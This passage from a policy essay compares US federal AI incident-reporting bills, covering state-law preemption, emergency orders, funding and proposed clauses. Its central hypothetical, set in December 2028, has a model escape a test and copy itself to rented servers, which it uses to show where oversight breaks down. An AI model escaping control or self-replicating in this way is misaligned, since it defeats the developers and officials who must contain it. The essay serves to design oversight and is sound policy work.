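Under the July FRONTIER text, no state could "adopt or enforce" new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

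Such a clause can take effect without any action by a federal agency. If California sued a company for failing to report an incident, the company could cite the federal law in court, even if federal officials had stopped enforcing it years before. But the federal duties would depend heavily on officials who collect reports and bring cases. A hostile administration could therefore, without repealing anything, leave the country with less protection than it had before Congress acted.

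The July clause also covered more developers than the federal duties that replaced the state laws. FRONTIER regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the preemption clause applied to anyone who builds or trains an AI model. Read literally, it would have stopped states from requiring incident reports about smaller models, which the federal law did not cover.

The three-year limit in the Great American draft is a safeguard, because preemption would end if Congress did nothing. But if Congress passed the draft in July 2027, preemption would last until July 2030, while CAISI's funding authorization would expire in 2029. State laws could still be preempted while CAISI waited for funds.

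Support for preempting state AI laws has weakened. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but by December all three leading new bills let stronger state laws stand, an approach lawyers call a federal floor.

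### The case for one national rule

Developers sell the same model across the country, so state rules can overlap in a way that building codes don't. One incident might require reports to several states, with different deadlines and slightly different definitions. Engineers who are trying to contain a model would have to help lawyers with every report. A few large states could also set the standard in practice for the other states, whose voters had no part in choosing it.

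The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging what incident reporting costs. Most of the 131 laws are also not relevant here, since Trahan's office named only three state laws as closely related to FRONTIER.

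Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, made the better argument in asking for uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Obernolte's office). Congress could address much of this problem by creating one incident form and requiring states to accept it, while leaving them free to investigate and sue. Critics of the June draft told Roll Call that states had been a backstop on technology while Congress stalled, and a common form would let states keep that role.

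### An incident in December 2028

Suppose Congress passes one of these bills on July 1, 2027. On December 4, 2028, a developer finds that a model has escaped a test and copied itself to rented servers. The developer can't be sure it has found every copy. A new president who campaigned against the law takes office on January 20, 2029.

The response would start well under FRONTIER's July text, which requires the developer to report by December 7. Suppose the outgoing commerce secretary issues a provisional order on December 11 suspending the model. That order lasts at most 45 days, until January 25. To replace it with a final order, the secretary must first give the developer 10 days to ask for a hearing, then has up to 30 days to hold one and decide. If the developer applies on the last day and the secretary needs the full time, the decision comes on inauguration day, January 20.

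The new secretary could then let the order lapse by not acting. Even a final order would expire after 90 days without a new finding. No other part of the federal government, including the president, could restrict the model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill allows such restrictions only through these orders.

The table shows what would still work after January 20.

| | Great American draft | FRONTIER, July text |
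|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Filed with CAISI by December 19, but new officials decide what to do with it | Filed by December 7, with the same weakness |
| Emergency order | None | Ends by January 25 unless the secretary makes it final |
| Outside audits | Continue while CAISI keeps auditors licensed | Yearly compliance audits continue without a federal licence. Deeper assessments need licensed assessors |
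| State attorneys general | Those who opted in can see reports, and states can seek injunctions | Can see reports and sue, if the under secretary has set up the opt-in |
| State AI incident laws | Probably displaced until July 2030 | Displaced. The November revision would keep stronger ones |
| Private claims | Injured people can sue under ordinary law, and whistleblowers have new protection | Injured people can sue under ordinary law |

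State attorneys general are the most useful survivors in both columns, but FRONTIER lets the Justice Department pause a state's case by filing its own over the same violations. The pause lasts until the federal case ends, so a hostile department could file a case and make little effort to resolve it.

The deeper assessments may not have begun by then either. The largest developers get a year to hire an assessor, but that year starts only when the under secretary first licenses a firm with room for clients, so it would never start if no firm were licensed.

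The November revision would change the outcome more than any other amendment, because California, New York and Illinois could still enforce laws at least as strong as the federal one. These states could demand information and seek penalties, though they could not easily order a nationwide suspension.

The SAFE draft would also keep stronger state laws, but most of its duties would start on January 1, 2029, four weeks after the incident. The emergency power would be available in December, and the new commerce secretary would inherit it in January. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three leading bills, partly because government evaluators would work inside the companies, but they call the 18-month wait its biggest problem. Some delay is reasonable for the evaluators, whom the government has yet to hire, but companies need far less time to start reporting incidents.

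### Clauses that would close the gaps

These clauses are in plain words, and a legislative drafter would need to define several terms. The cost figures are illustrations.

1. **Reports.** "A developer shall report within 72 hours any event in which a model enters a system without permission, gets around a control or acts outside its test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. Every three months the developer shall search its test records for events it missed. These duties begin 90 days after enactment, even if no agency has issued rules." The cost is staff time and a large number of minor reports. A one-page form for harmless events would reduce both.

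2. **Copies and state lawsuits.** "The developer shall send each report to the federal agency, the Government Accountability Office and any state attorney general who requests it. A federal lawsuit shall not pause a state's lawsuit for more than 90 days." More copies make it likelier that details of a security weakness will leak, so recipients would need secure systems. A company might also face several cases at once, and a cap on combined penalties would be fair.

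3. **State law.** "This Act does not displace a state law that protects the public at least as well." Companies would pay for this by complying with more than one law. If preemption is the price of passing the bill, a fallback could say: "No state law is displaced while the federal agency has no Senate-confirmed head, or is more than 90 days late with a required report." A court could check either fact. It would be risky to let GAO decide, because in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave GAO's head executive power over budget cuts.

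4. **Money.** "Large developers shall together pay $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The agency shall collect the fee and spend it on testing and incident response, without a further vote." If ten developers split this equally, each would pay $10 million. FRONTIER's highest tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so the fee would be at most 0.3 percent of such a company's average yearly spending. Smaller developers should pay less. The fee should have no expiry date, and the fund would still need some opening money in case Congress suspended the fee early.

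5. **Investigation.** "A separate board shall investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. It shall not issue licences, rules or fines. Developers shall preserve all relevant records until it finishes." Forty staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $16 million a year. A hostile Justice Department might also refuse to help the board obtain records.

6. **Emergency orders.** "An order remains in force until the secretary publishes a finding that the danger has passed, or a court ends it. The developer may have a court hearing within 14 days." This stops an order from expiring through silence, although a hostile secretary could still publish a weak finding. A mistake would be expensive. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $27 million a day if all its sales stopped. FRONTIER normally keeps courts away from provisional orders, so an early hearing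 would be a fair exchange for a longer order.

7. **Adjustment.** "The agency may raise or lower the compute threshold and may add an individual model, with published reasons." FRONTIER would only let the under secretary raise it, although falling training costs may require the opposite. Smaller developers would have less certainty about whether the law covered them. The model review clause for preparedness laws would fit here too.

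Congress also needs to decide which committees will read the results. FRONTIER would send emergency orders to four committees, and the July bill itself went to two in the House. A single AI committee in each chamber would make responsibility clearer and give a few members time to learn the subject. Either chamber could create one by changing its own rules, without the president's approval. Existing committees would probably resist, as they did after the 9/11 Commission.

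### Whether rules for AI should last

The best objection to a lasting AI incident law is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to know which rules should be permanent. The bills in Congress are good evidence for this. In June the leading draft listed no emergency power and displaced state laws. Six months later, the three leading bills all gave the government power to block dangerous models, and none displaced stronger state laws. If Congress had passed the June draft and made it hard to change, it would have locked in a view that many of its members soon abandoned.

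A weak law can also use up the chance to pass a stronger one. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) makes this criticism of a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which he considers weaker than FRONTIER. The danger is real but depends on what the law does. A law that only requires reports would give legislators evidence for a later bill, but displacing state rules would remove protections in the meantime.

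The objection is therefore much stronger against some clauses than others. A duty to report when a model breaks into someone else's computer doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, and neither does a fee or a duty to preserve records. Those can be permanent, with definitions that officials can update. Licensing every advanced model, as MONITOR would, or letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, as SAFE proposes, depends more on present knowledge being right. Such powers may prove necessary, but they should expire after a few years unless Congress renews them, and their expiry should not affect the reporting duty or its funding.
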